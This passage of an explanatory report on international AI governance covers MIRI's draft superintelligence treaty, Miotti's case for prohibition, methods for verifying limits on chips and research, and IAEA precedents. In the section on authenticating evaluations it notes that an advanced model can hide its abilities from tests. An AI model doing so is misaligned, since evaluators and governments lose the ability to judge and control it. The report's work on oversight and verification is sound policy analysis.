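The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of 6, but its results range from 1 to 50 depending on the models it compares, so the rate is not well known. A December 2025 analysis by MIRI suggests the rate might be 60 for developers catching up with abilities others have already reached.

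Lowering the limits cannot solve this for long. At a factor of 3 per year, the technical body would have to divide them by 27 after three years to keep the same protection, which would reduce a sixteen-chip limit to about half a chip. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which the paper describes as morally undesirable and possibly unworkable.

The draft treaty addresses this by restricting research. The restriction would not have to be perfect. If it slowed progress from a factor of 3 a year to 1.2, the same 27-fold fall would take about eighteen years instead of three. The paper also presents the restriction as feasible, since the top AI companies employ only around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

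*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 per cent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from the LSTM, an older design, to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The gains were small in tiny models and grew with scale. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, just above the treaty's lower threshold, the switch cut the compute needed by a factor of about 350. If progress comes in a few large jumps, slowing the average rate is less reassuring, because one secret discovery could cancel out years of slower progress. However, a small group might struggle to recognise such a discovery if its benefits appear only in models too large for the group to train.

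The treaty mainly limits training, but some newer models improve by doing more computation when they answer a question. Its authors acknowledge this further gap. In August 2025, they judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much on their own. Companies have released far more capable models since then. If an existing model could do that research, a government would also have to control how people use it, which would require much more intrusive monitoring.

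### What the world would give up

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats a moratorium sympathetically but describes the possible benefits of superintelligence as enormous, including breakthroughs in science, medicine and productivity. If a halt were needless, its victims would include people who died of a disease that a safe superintelligence would have cured.

Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty means giving up useful AI and would hurt industry and financial markets. But they argue that existing models would stay in use, chip factories could keep running, and the technical body could exempt systems for medicine or self-driving cars. They think the remaining loss is worth it because the alternative is a race that might kill everyone.

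The exemptions would preserve fewer of AI's benefits than they seem to. A system that reads X-rays is easy to exempt, but a model that helps a biologist plan experiments, read papers and write code is useful because of its general abilities, which the treaty limits. Either Council member could also veto an exemption for reasons unrelated to safety, such as holding back a rival's drug industry.

Still, a halt would only delay most of the benefits. A cure found in 2060 would help everyone born afterwards, whereas extinction would leave nobody to help. The comparison depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how long the halt lasts, and a five-year pause is much easier to defend on these grounds than one of several decades. According to the paper, leaders could shorten the halt if the evidence improved.

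### Who would control the monitors?

The draft would let governments interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in selected organisations. Governments could also use these powers against people who pose no danger. *Escaping the AI Safety Dystopia* (2025), a blog critique, called an earlier plan by members of the same team an "unsettlingly authoritarian roadmap" and warned that it might do more harm than the danger it was meant to prevent.

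Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse parts of the treaty, but argue that the present course is worse because an obedient superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. They would limit abuse by defining the powers narrowly, sharing control between countries and making the work transparent. They would also give whistleblowers protection and asylum.

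This reply is strong for readers who expect superintelligence soon, but for others it compares powers that governments would certainly gain with a concentration of power that might never happen. Some of the precedents are also less comforting than the paper suggests. It mentions that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, including of Americans, which many readers will take as a warning. It also cites the US rules that treated encryption as a weapon until 1996 and held back its civilian use.

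The ban on teaching and publishing would face a legal challenge in the United States. The nearest precedent is a law that makes certain nuclear information secret from the moment it is created. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether that law violates the right to free speech.

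### If a major power refuses

According to the proposal, neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to sign such a treaty. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, has argued that a moratorium would only help rivals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reports the institute's main example, Alibaba's chief executive Eddie Wu, who announced a plan to reach superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion.

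Scher and colleagues answer that a government which understood the danger would want to stop for its own sake. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* makes a related case with game theory, and a simple example shows when the reasoning works. Suppose a government values winning the race at 100, a halt on both sides at 60, losing at 0 and a catastrophe at −1,000. Let *p* be the chance that building superintelligence ends in catastrophe. If its rival has stopped, the value of racing alone is:

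100 × (1 − *p*) − 1,000 × *p*

At a risk of 10 per cent, racing has an expected value of −10, far worse than the 60 from stopping. At 1 per cent, the expected value of racing is 89, so the government races. The two choices are equal at a risk of about 3.6 per cent.

Even a government that fears catastrophe might join a race if its rival is racing anyway, because staying out would not remove the risk and would give up the chance of winning. Two governments that both put the risk at 10 per cent could therefore settle into either a halt or a race, depending on what each expects the other to do. This is why the draft treaty puts so much weight on checking compliance. But governments must first be persuaded that the risk is serious, because no inspection system would hold back one that puts it at 1 per cent.

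For now, MIRI suggests working toward the treaty in stages. The two countries would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, and would begin tracking chips within their borders. They would then set up secure channels between officials and warn each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits. The incident channel announced in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage, but neither government has accepted a limit on training or a duty to announce training runs.

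A nuclear-armed country that stayed outside the treaty would be the hardest case. Abecassis presents the coalition as a defensive military alliance between former rivals, and the draft gives outsiders a reason to join, since members can buy chips and non-members mostly can't. But if Russia, say, obtained enough chips and refused every appeal, the coalition would have to either tolerate the project or attack a country that could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The authors acknowledge that leaders might face a choice between bad risks. They rely on the threat of force to deter such a project, which works only if the other country believes the threat.

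### Miotti's case for prohibition

Andrea Miotti, founder and chief executive of the campaign group ControlAI, also wants a ban but starts with national policy. He made the case in a June 2026 essay for the magazine Persuasion.

Miotti argues that international security assumes people control the most dangerous weapons. A superintelligence would be an agent with its own objectives, so owning one would not mean controlling it. He sees no technical solution in sight, and cites Amodei's estimate that people understand perhaps 3 per cent of what happens inside AI models. Even if one scientist found a solution, another company could still go ahead without it. He therefore thinks that export controls and testing before release, the measures Washington had turned to by then, do not address the main danger.

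Miotti wants the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and then build an international agreement on the principle of "trust but verify". Members would respond to outsiders with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence. He doesn't mention air strikes. In a second essay, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), he urges governments not to wait for "another warning shot".

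Congress could pass a domestic ban without China's consent, and the ban would show Beijing that the United States was serious. However, Scher and colleagues estimate that it would gain only about six months unless other countries followed. Miotti's essay for Persuasion also gives no compute threshold, so it leaves open when building a better model becomes building a superintelligence, a question the MIRI team tried to answer. A company could deny until very late that it had reached that point.

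His nuclear comparison is weaker than he suggests. He answers doubts about cooperation by noting that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all built nuclear weapons despite efforts to stop their spread, as Scher and colleagues point out, and a ban on superintelligence could fail if just one project succeeded in building it. Fear of retaliation may also explain much of the restraint since 1945, and that fear would not restrain a machine that nobody controlled.

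*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) raises a different doubt, that prohibition alone rarely stops a technology and may drive it underground or abroad. Miotti's best reply is that large AI data centres are hard to hide, since they use as much electricity as small cities. The Federation of American Scientists followed the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates using free satellite images. Miotti expects monitoring to get harder as chips and algorithms improve, and thinks that within a few years the resources needed could become too small to monitor.

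## How inspectors could verify limits on chips and research

The limits in MIRI's draft treaty would mean little unless each government could tell whether the other was keeping them. In the draft, Aaron Scher and colleagues would require members to accept continuous on-site checks of how declared data centres use their chips, but they leave the choice of methods to the treaty's technical body. Scher and Lisa Thiergart had already examined the options in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, dated November 2024 and released more widely in June 2025. The paper divides verification into three tasks: locating AI chips, confirming that known chips are not running a large training job, and confirming that reported evaluations are authentic.

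They assume that the cheater is a government that can spend billions of dollars on AI and perhaps billions more on evading inspection. They therefore want checks that make cheating many times harder, for example by slowing a forbidden training run more than 100-fold. Weaker checks could still help if combined.

### Locating the chips

Each country would first declare where its AI chips are, how many it has and who owns them. Inspectors would then visit the declared data centres and check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips against the register. Cameras and guarded exits would keep anyone from moving chips between visits. All of this uses existing technology, and Scher and Thiergart think most of it could be ready within a year. But governments would have to let foreign inspectors in, and companies sold millions of AI chips before anyone kept a central list.

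New chips are easier to track because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the factory and check that it arrives at a declared site.

Inspectors could also check a chip's location remotely. A server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server in Frankfurt receives the reply four milliseconds after sending the message, the chip can be at most 600 kilometres away. A slow reply is weak evidence that the chip is far away, since network delays could also explain it, but timings from several servers narrow the area. Anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place, and nobody has tested current chips hard enough to know whether they would withstand attacks by a determined state.

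Scher and Thiergart estimated that secure location checks of this kind would take two to four years to develop. A sealed box holding the chip and a small monitoring processor might take one or two years to develop, plus another year to manufacture and install. The box would disable the chip if someone tampered with it, but each government would need to be confident that the other had not hidden a back door inside.

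### Small and hidden facilities

A register covers only declared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements and found that most of the attention goes to controlling known facilities. They expect the search for unknown ones to fail first, because a smaller data centre looks more like an ordinary building. The table combines their figures with the time each facility would need to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, calculated from the chip speed and 50 per cent utilisation in the previous section.

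| Size in H100 chips | Power | What an outsider could notice | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building of that size | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Little, since it fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 months |

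Satellites work well only for the first row of the table. The evidence for this is thin and comes mainly from one researcher's program for recognising data centres in satellite images. In its sample, the program found every facility above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones, though there were only four. Intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten think a state that tried hard to hide chips might conceal 10,000 to 100,000 of them, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

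Sales records help show how many chips could be missing. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Most of those chips probably belong to small firms that nobody has looked into. Even so, a government that hid 1% of the missing chips would have enough for the 10,000-chip facility in the table.

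This supports Scher and Thiergart's preference for tracking chips over searching for secret buildings. It also means the first declaration matters most, because a chip left out of it may never be registered.

### Confirming what known chips are doing

The crudest method is to switch the chips off, which is the draft treaty's fallback and which inspectors can confirm from the power supply. Inspectors could also read the code. Neither method needs new technology, but switching the chips off means losing all the useful work they could do, and reading the code exposes some of the most valuable secrets a company or government has.

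Yonadav Shavit worked out an early alternative in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a language model made by DeepMind. The idea is to have developers keep records that an inspector can test. In the form Scher and Thiergart describe, it would go roughly like this:

1. The developer declares a training job and keeps everything needed to repeat it, including the data, the settings and copies of the model saved at regular intervals.
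2. Inspectors choose a short stretch of the job and run it again, starting from one saved copy, in a data centre that both sides trust.
3. If the result matches the next saved copy, they have good evidence that the declared work took place.
4. They add up the chip time they have confirmed and subtract it from the time the chips could have worked. The remainder must be too small for a forbidden job.

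Suppose a data centre has 1,000 H100s, which can provide 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors verify how 500,000 of those were used, 220,000 remain unaccounted for. That is too few for a training job of 10²⁴ FLOP, which needs about 281,000. But a training job can stop and resume, and a second month like the first would bring the unaccounted total to 440,000, which is enough for the job. Inspectors would therefore have to carry the balance forward instead of starting afresh each month.

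The accounting is also less exact than this suggests. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so they may do 50% more work than the declared job strictly requires. An operator could exaggerate this extra work to hide undeclared computation. Governments would also still have to build the trusted data centre in the second step, and each would worry about what the other had put in it.

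Scher and Thiergart find another method promising because it needs no access to code. Inspectors would divide the chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and only slow ones to the outside. When thousands of chips train one model together, they constantly exchange corrections to its parameters. For a model with 200 billion parameters at two bytes each, one full set of corrections is 400 gigabytes, too much for the slow connections to carry. They could still carry a chatbot's answers, which take up a few kilobytes of text each.

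They think this could be ready within a year with ordinary networking equipment, cameras and visits. But it might block legitimate work with video, and researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication. It also suits a higher limit than MIRI's, because a single group of 128 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP on its own in about three months.

### Three experiments with real chips

Training and inference (running a finished model to answer users) load a chip differently, so inspectors might be able to tell them apart from outside. Researchers tested this in three experiments in 2026.

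Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to detect hidden training from readings that chips already report, such as power and temperature. They collected data from 93 training jobs (59 of which they had disguised as other work), 40 inference jobs and 19 tasks unrelated to machine learning. Their program was about 98 per cent accurate across nine types of chip, but it caught only 43 per cent of cases that used the hardest disguise. A more basic problem is that the operator's own software passes on the readings, so a dishonest operator could fake them.

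In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided that problem by clamping their own sensor around the power cable of an Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other tasks. Their program separated training, inference and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy, even for previously unseen AI models. Training stands out mainly because the chip briefly draws less current whenever it updates the model's parameters.

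They then made 680 recordings of disguised training. For three of the four disguises, the program detected at least 99 per cent of cases without having seen that disguise before. For the fourth, it detected between 48 and 88 per cent, depending on the model, and at least 98 per cent once they added a rule aimed at that disguise. The last figure is therefore weak evidence of how well the program would detect a new disguise. The disguises cut training speed by between 28 and 69 per cent. At worst, a job would take a little over three times as long, far short of the hundredfold delay that Scher and Thiergart want.

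Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current while a chip did its declared work and had a program flag anything else, rather than teaching the program to recognise training. An inspector using this method does not have to guess how someone might disguise a training job.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of electric current from one H200 chip. A detection program flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches that contained training, across five kinds of disguise that were new to it. In a day of continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of work without hidden training.

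That rate is excellent for one chip, but if 10,000 chips in a data centre each had a sensor with the same false-alarm rate, inspectors would face more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. They could probably reduce this by ignoring isolated alarms or combining sensors, but Kimpson did not test that. The rate is also uncertain, because the chip was active for only about half an hour of those 8.8 hours.

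An alarm also shows only that the work differs from the declaration. The cause might be secret training or a physics simulation that somebody forgot to list. The method can also fail if the operator manages to run training while inspectors record the "normal" pattern, because the program may then accept training as normal from then on. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors control the recording and later run known training jobs to test whether the alarm still works.

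These measurements are encouraging, but they are far from an inspection system. Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters, less than a thousandth of the 200 billion in the example above. Kimpson's experiment and Gargiulo and Kulp's each used one H200 hosted by the same company, Amodo Design, so the two results are less independent than they look. Neither experiment included an operator who studied the detector and adapted to it, as a government would.

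### Records that do not reveal secrets

Any method that relies on records has to stop the operator from changing them later and stop the inspector from reading more than the agreement allows. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device at the entrance to a data centre that would do both by computing a hash of all the data passing in or out. A hash is a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. Changing one letter of a file changes its hash, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash.

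The inspectors would receive only hashes of the data, and the operator would keep the data itself. The inspectors could later pick a hash and ask for the matching data, which would go to a secure facility for checking without any inspector reading it. The operator could monitor the line to the inspectors through a passive splitter in the optical cable and confirm that only hashes were leaving. Neither side would have to trust a processor supplied by the other.

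Cankaya and colleagues have designed this device but not built it. They estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. The device would monitor the cables leaving the building, but not the computation on the chips. An operator could still run a forbidden job, but would have trouble getting the resulting model out through those cables. A government willing to use the model in the same building would not need to move it out.

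Secrecy also limits the sensors inspectors can use. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that attackers have reconstructed parts of an AI model from the electrical and magnetic emissions of the chip running it. An operator would therefore want to know exactly what an inspector's probe can record and where the recording goes. Scher and Thiergart suggest building AI data centres well away from military sites, so that inspectors can enter a data centre without gaining access to a military site.

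### How many records to check

Inspectors could not check every record, but a random sample can be surprisingly effective. If a share *p* of the records conceal a breach and inspectors check *k* of them, then:

chance of meeting at least one breach = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If 1 per cent of the records conceal a breach and inspectors check 300 at random, the chance that none of the 300 conceals a breach is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The inspectors therefore have about a 95 per cent chance of checking at least one record that does. Rarer breaches require more checks, and Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 give a 96 per cent chance when one record in a thousand is false. The total number of records hardly affects these chances, provided it is much larger than the sample.

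The 95 per cent depends on several assumptions:

- Inspectors recognise every breach they meet. If they recognise only half, the chance of catching one falls to about 78 per cent.
- The operator has declared all the records. If the forbidden job ran on chips that are not in the register, checking 300 records or 300,000 will not find it.
- The choice is random, and the operator can neither predict it nor alter a record afterwards.
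- Breaches really make up 1 per cent. If the operator can confine the evidence to one record in 30,000, then 300 checks have only a 1 per cent chance of finding it.

The first two assumptions are the weakest. The first requires good tests and skilled people to recognise a breach, and the second raises the problem of hidden facilities again. Hashes and random selection can take care of the third.

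### Confirming that an evaluation is authentic

Suppose the United States and China agree that no company may release a model that scores above a set level on a test of biological weapons knowledge. A developer in one country says its new model passed. The other government wants to confirm that the developer ran the test, and that it tested the same model it is about to release.

The evidence would again be a hash, this time of the model's weights and the code that runs it. During the test, a protected area of the chip, called a trusted execution environment, would compute the hash and sign it with the chip's key. When the model goes on sale, an inspector would ask for the hash of the version in use. If the two hashes match, the inspector knows the public is using the model that was tested, without having seen the weights. The test questions can be kept secret from the developer in the same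 way.

But developers often adjust a model between an outside test and its release, and even a harmless correction would change the hash. They could keep a tamper-proof log of every change, so inspectors could tell a small repair from a different model, but this is harder to build. Scher and Thiergart consider the basic problem nearly solved in principle, and estimate that making the solution secure against a state would take one to four years. Until then, inspectors could sit beside the developer's staff during the test, or repeat some of it later through the public service and check whether the scores match.

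An authentic test result may still be misleading, because a model can hide its abilities. Scher and Thiergart say it may be impossible to prove that a test has brought out the full ability of a sufficiently advanced system. Of their three tasks, verifying test results would therefore probably give the least protection against superintelligence, even if engineers solved all the problems with hashes and keys.

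### Six layers, and how ready they are

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the research organisation RAND that had not been peer-reviewed, reaches a more hopeful conclusion. Drawing on the literature and 18 expert interviews, it describes six layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use devices outside the chips, with taps on the cables between them and sensors for things like power. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews, and national intelligence services.

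They argue that each of the six layers, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, so a cheater would have to defeat all of them. That is a good reason to build several, but the layers may not fail independently. For example, a government able to vet everyone in a secret project for loyalty would weaken both the whistleblower and interview layers.

The disagreement between the two reports is smaller than it appears, because Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Such projects need a visible building and a large staff, which make cheating hard to hide. MIRI's treaty would require inspectors to account for clusters as small as seventeen chips. Baker and colleagues may be right to be optimistic about catching the next giant training run, but that wouldn't show that anyone could enforce the treaty.

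The two reports largely agree that methods based on people and visits could start soon, while the technical ones need years of work and testing by skilled attackers. The table gives Scher and Thiergart's 2024 estimates of development time.

| Tool | What it would check | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips, with inspectors counting them | Location | Under 1 year |
| Timed signals from the chip | Location | 2 to 4 years |
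| Slow connections between groups of chips | Large training jobs | Under 1 year |
| Power patterns of declared work | Large training jobs | Under 2 years |
| Re-running part of a declared job | Large training jobs | 1 to 5 years |
| Monitoring processor in a sealed box | Location and large training jobs | 2 to 5 years |
| Matching hashes of tested and released models | Evaluations | 1 to 4 years |
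| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost anything | Under 1 year |

These are rough guesses about what engineers could do with funding, not a timetable. The fourth row already looks optimistic. Two years after the estimate, Kimpson knew of no earlier experiment that had tested the method from outside the chip against an operator who wanted to hide something, and his own experiment covered only one chip.

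### Checking what researchers do

The draft treaty's restrictions on research would be much harder to check than its limits on chips, because inspectors can't track ideas by serial number as they can chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible methods without taking a position on which research to forbid. They fall into four groups.

- **Finding secret projects.** Governments would protect and reward whistleblowers, interview researchers, search premises under international warrants, gather intelligence and run sting operations.
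- **Watching declared organisations.** Companies likely to do forbidden research would host full-time auditors, let an AI system review their code, register their research plans and submit papers before publication. Their staff might have monitoring software on their work computers.
- **Checking declared chips.** Inspectors would review large training jobs for new methods, and automatic filters would look for forbidden research in what people ask AI models to do.
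- **Containing what exists.** Companies would guard their algorithms and data, and avoid building or releasing models able to do AI research themselves.

Many of these measures have precedents. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests extending the draft treaty's offer of asylum to whistleblowers' families. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff. It also lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which the host may not refuse. No member has demanded such an inspection, so it is hard to say whether this would work against a great power.

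Scher cites an analysis that found developers had worked out about half of the new techniques in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s. No known method could find every cluster that small. But many ideas that look good in small experiments fail at full scale, so a secret laboratory would still need far more chips to test them. If it ran those tests in a large declared data centre, inspectors reviewing the training code might notice the unfamiliar method.

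People who know about a secret project could also expose it. Suppose 50 researchers know and each has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. By the sampling formula, the chance that at least one reports it is about 64 per cent. If AI systems did most of the research and only five people knew, the chance would be about 10 per cent. The real numbers could be very different, especially in a country where whistleblowers fear for their families. But automation would weaken this method, which is the easiest to introduce, and Scher expects AI systems to do a large share of AI research by the time any such agreement takes effect. However, he notes that constant surveillance of AI systems raises fewer objections than constant surveillance of people.

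### The cost to privacy and science

There are serious objections to verification methods that focus on people. Scher acknowledges that governments could abuse these powers, as they could other parts of the draft treaty. But some methods are much riskier than others. A reporting line for whistleblowers intrudes on almost nobody, while monitoring software, searches and lie detectors affect many people who have done nothing wrong.

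Lie detection could lead inspectors to accuse many innocent researchers. If they tested 10,000 researchers, ten of whom were secretly breaking the rules, with a method that is right 90 per cent of the time, they would catch nine of the ten and wrongly accuse 999 others. Polygraphs may be less accurate than that, since scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. Scher would use them only to prompt further investigation, but an investigation can itself end a career, and a government could easily start one against a critic.

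Reviewing research before publication would harm science in a less visible way. Suppose a hospital researcher finds a way to use a tenth of the usual computing power to train a model that reads X-rays. The treaty permits medical AI, but her method might also make general-purpose models cheaper to train. The reviewers would have to predict what others could do with it, which Scher admits is inherently difficult. They would also have a reason to be too strict, because people would blame them for approving a dangerous paper but would never hear of a useful one they had stopped.

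Scher suggests some safeguards. Automated tools could examine code and report only apparent breaches, so that no person reads the rest. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches, and a researcher's own government could oversee interviews. The hospital researcher would also need protections such as a deadline for the decision, written reasons for it, and an appeal to people who had not made it. These would be fairly easy to provide, although explaining why a method is dangerous may reveal part of it.

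## An international agency, certification or a joint laboratory

Somebody has to employ the inspectors, decide what they may see and act on their reports. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho and colleagues describe four bodies that governments could create, drawing on existing organisations.

| Proposed body | Main job | Existing models |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Bring experts to a shared view of benefits and risks | The UN's climate panel |
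| Advanced AI Governance Organisation | Set standards, help countries adopt them, perhaps monitor compliance | The UN's civil aviation agency, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give poorer countries access to the technology | The vaccine alliance Gavi |
| AI Safety Project | Pool researchers, computing power and access to models for safety research | The physics laboratory CERN |

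The UN's scientific panel now does part of the commission's job, and China's proposed organisation would do much of the collaborative's. No international body yet has the power to monitor frontier developers. Ho and colleagues also warned that the safety project could draw safety researchers away from the companies that build the models and then fail to get access to those models.

### An agency with inspectors

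In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leading OpenAI, wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. For any project above a threshold of ability or of resources such as compute, the agency could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how widely they deployed a system. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the next month that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one.

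The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has less power than some proposed AI agencies modeled on it would have. It cannot fine anyone or shut down a plant. Its inspectors report to a board of 35 governments, which can refer a country to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. In June 2025 the board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and within weeks Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency.

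An AI agency on this model could announce that a laboratory in Texas or Hangzhou had broken the rules, but the government concerned could veto any punishment. The agency would mainly provide information that other governments trusted.

### What nuclear inspectors could see, and what Iraq hid

The IAEA opened in 1957. From the early 1970s, countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons had to declare all their nuclear material and let the agency check it. Inspectors measured the material at agreed points in declared plants, and relied on seals and cameras between visits. The central calculation works like a shop's stocktaking:

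material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 30 should have 90. If inspectors measure 89.2, the missing 0.8 kilograms could be due to theft or imprecise measurement. The agency treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. At a plant that handles 800 kilograms a year, a measurement error of 1 per cent is 8 kilograms.

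Iraq had joined the treaty and passed these checks. Inspectors visited its Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year and found the declared material there. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on enriching uranium in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at sites the agency did not know about. The agency could have asked for a special inspection of an undeclared site, but it had no practice of doing so and little information about where to look.

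The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council ordered it to admit inspectors almost anywhere. That June, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed trucks carrying calutrons, large machines that use magnets to enrich uranium. The United States had abandoned this method after the 1940s, and few analysts expected anyone to revive it. Iraq had also begun a crash plan to make a single bomb from its declared reactor fuel between two inspections, but the war interrupted the plan.

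The Additional Protocol of 1997 was the agency's main response. A country that adopts it must also declare its uranium mines, its enrichment research, even if it involves no nuclear material, its factories for centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can get access at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site, and can wipe surfaces for microscopic particles of uranium. South Korea disclosed in 2004, a few months after the protocol took effect there, that its scientists had secretly enriched a fifth of a gram of uranium four years earlier.

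The protocol is voluntary. More than 140 countries have brought it into force, but North Korea never did, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021. So it probably does more to deter countries that want to look trustworthy than those that don't.

An AI agency that visited only declared data centres would repeat the mistake made in Iraq. It would need the equivalent of the Additional Protocol from the start, including access to every building on a site, declarations of research that uses few chips, and staff who consider how a cheater might use a method everyone else has abandoned. The methods for inspecting chips are early versions of such a system, but most assume that someone has told the inspectors where the chips are.

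A larger gap in the nuclear precedent is that the treaty exempts the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967. These include the United States and China, and they admit inspectors only to civilian sites they have offered. The IAEA's record therefore shows mainly that countries without nuclear weapons will accept inspection, whereas AI inspections are most needed in the United States and China, which lead in the technology.

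A better precedent is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles. Each country stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. But the treaty had only two members, its inspectors only had to count large metal objects, and it collapsed in 2019.

### Uranium, chips and model weights

The basic physics of nuclear bombs has been public for decades, but building one is still limited by the supply of enriched uranium, which is very hard to make. A country needs about six tonnes of natural uranium and a plant full of specialised machines to get the 25 kilograms of uranium-235 that the IAEA considers enough for one weapon.

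AI chips are a similar bottleneck for training, but they are easier to account for because inspectors can count them exactly, whereas measurements of plutonium have some error. Chips also lose their value within years, while uranium-235 stays usable for thousands of years.

The comparison breaks down once training ends.

| | Enriched uranium | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a thief copy it? | No | No | Yes, in minutes |
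| Does a theft leave a gap in the stock? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What could give it away? | Particles on surfaces, years later | Heat and electricity use while running | Network traffic during the copying |
| Does it have harmless uses? | Yes, mostly at low enrichment | Yes, nearly all of them | Yes, the same file can do both |

The weights of the 200-billion-parameter model from earlier sections fill 400 gigabytes. A thief could copy them in a little over five minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. The formula for missing material would show nothing missing, since the original would still be there. The thief would need about eight H100 chips to run the copy, half the number that MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep undeclared.

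Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, thinks an AI counterpart to the IAEA is unlikely for related reasons. In October 2026 he told the Russian news site Lenta.ru that calls for a comprehensive ban are politically understandable, but that supporters have to explain how it would be verified, which he considers practically impossible. He said the most advanced work may be secret, and the technology has huge numbers of users, spreads quickly and fits into many civilian and military systems. He also considers the Pentagon's attitude important, since American officers know how hard AI would be to control.

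Most of Kozyulin's reasons are good reasons to expect an agency to fail at controlling finished models. They are much weaker objections to an agency that monitored very large training runs, which need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity however many people later use the model. Secrecy alone doesn't show that such an agency would fail, since nuclear programmes were secret too. The agency would have to detect a dangerous model before or during training, and then rely on laboratories to keep the weights secure. The nuclear agency has more chances to catch a violation, because a country that has diverted uranium usually still has to turn it into a weapon.

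### Robinson and Üzümcü's case from experience

People who have run such institutions tend to be more hopeful. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons from 2010 to 2018, wrote *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026). It argues that the world has governed global dangers before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must do the same for AI.

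Robinson has pressed for this for several years through The Elders, a group of former leaders. In 2023 the group argued that the possible consequences of uncontrolled AI were too serious to let the industry regulate itself. After the 2024 Seoul AI summit, Robinson, then its chair, wrote that voluntary deals between companies and a few countries were not enough, and called for binding rules agreed worldwide. In September 2026 The Elders asked the United States and China to take the lead in starting negotiations on common safety standards.

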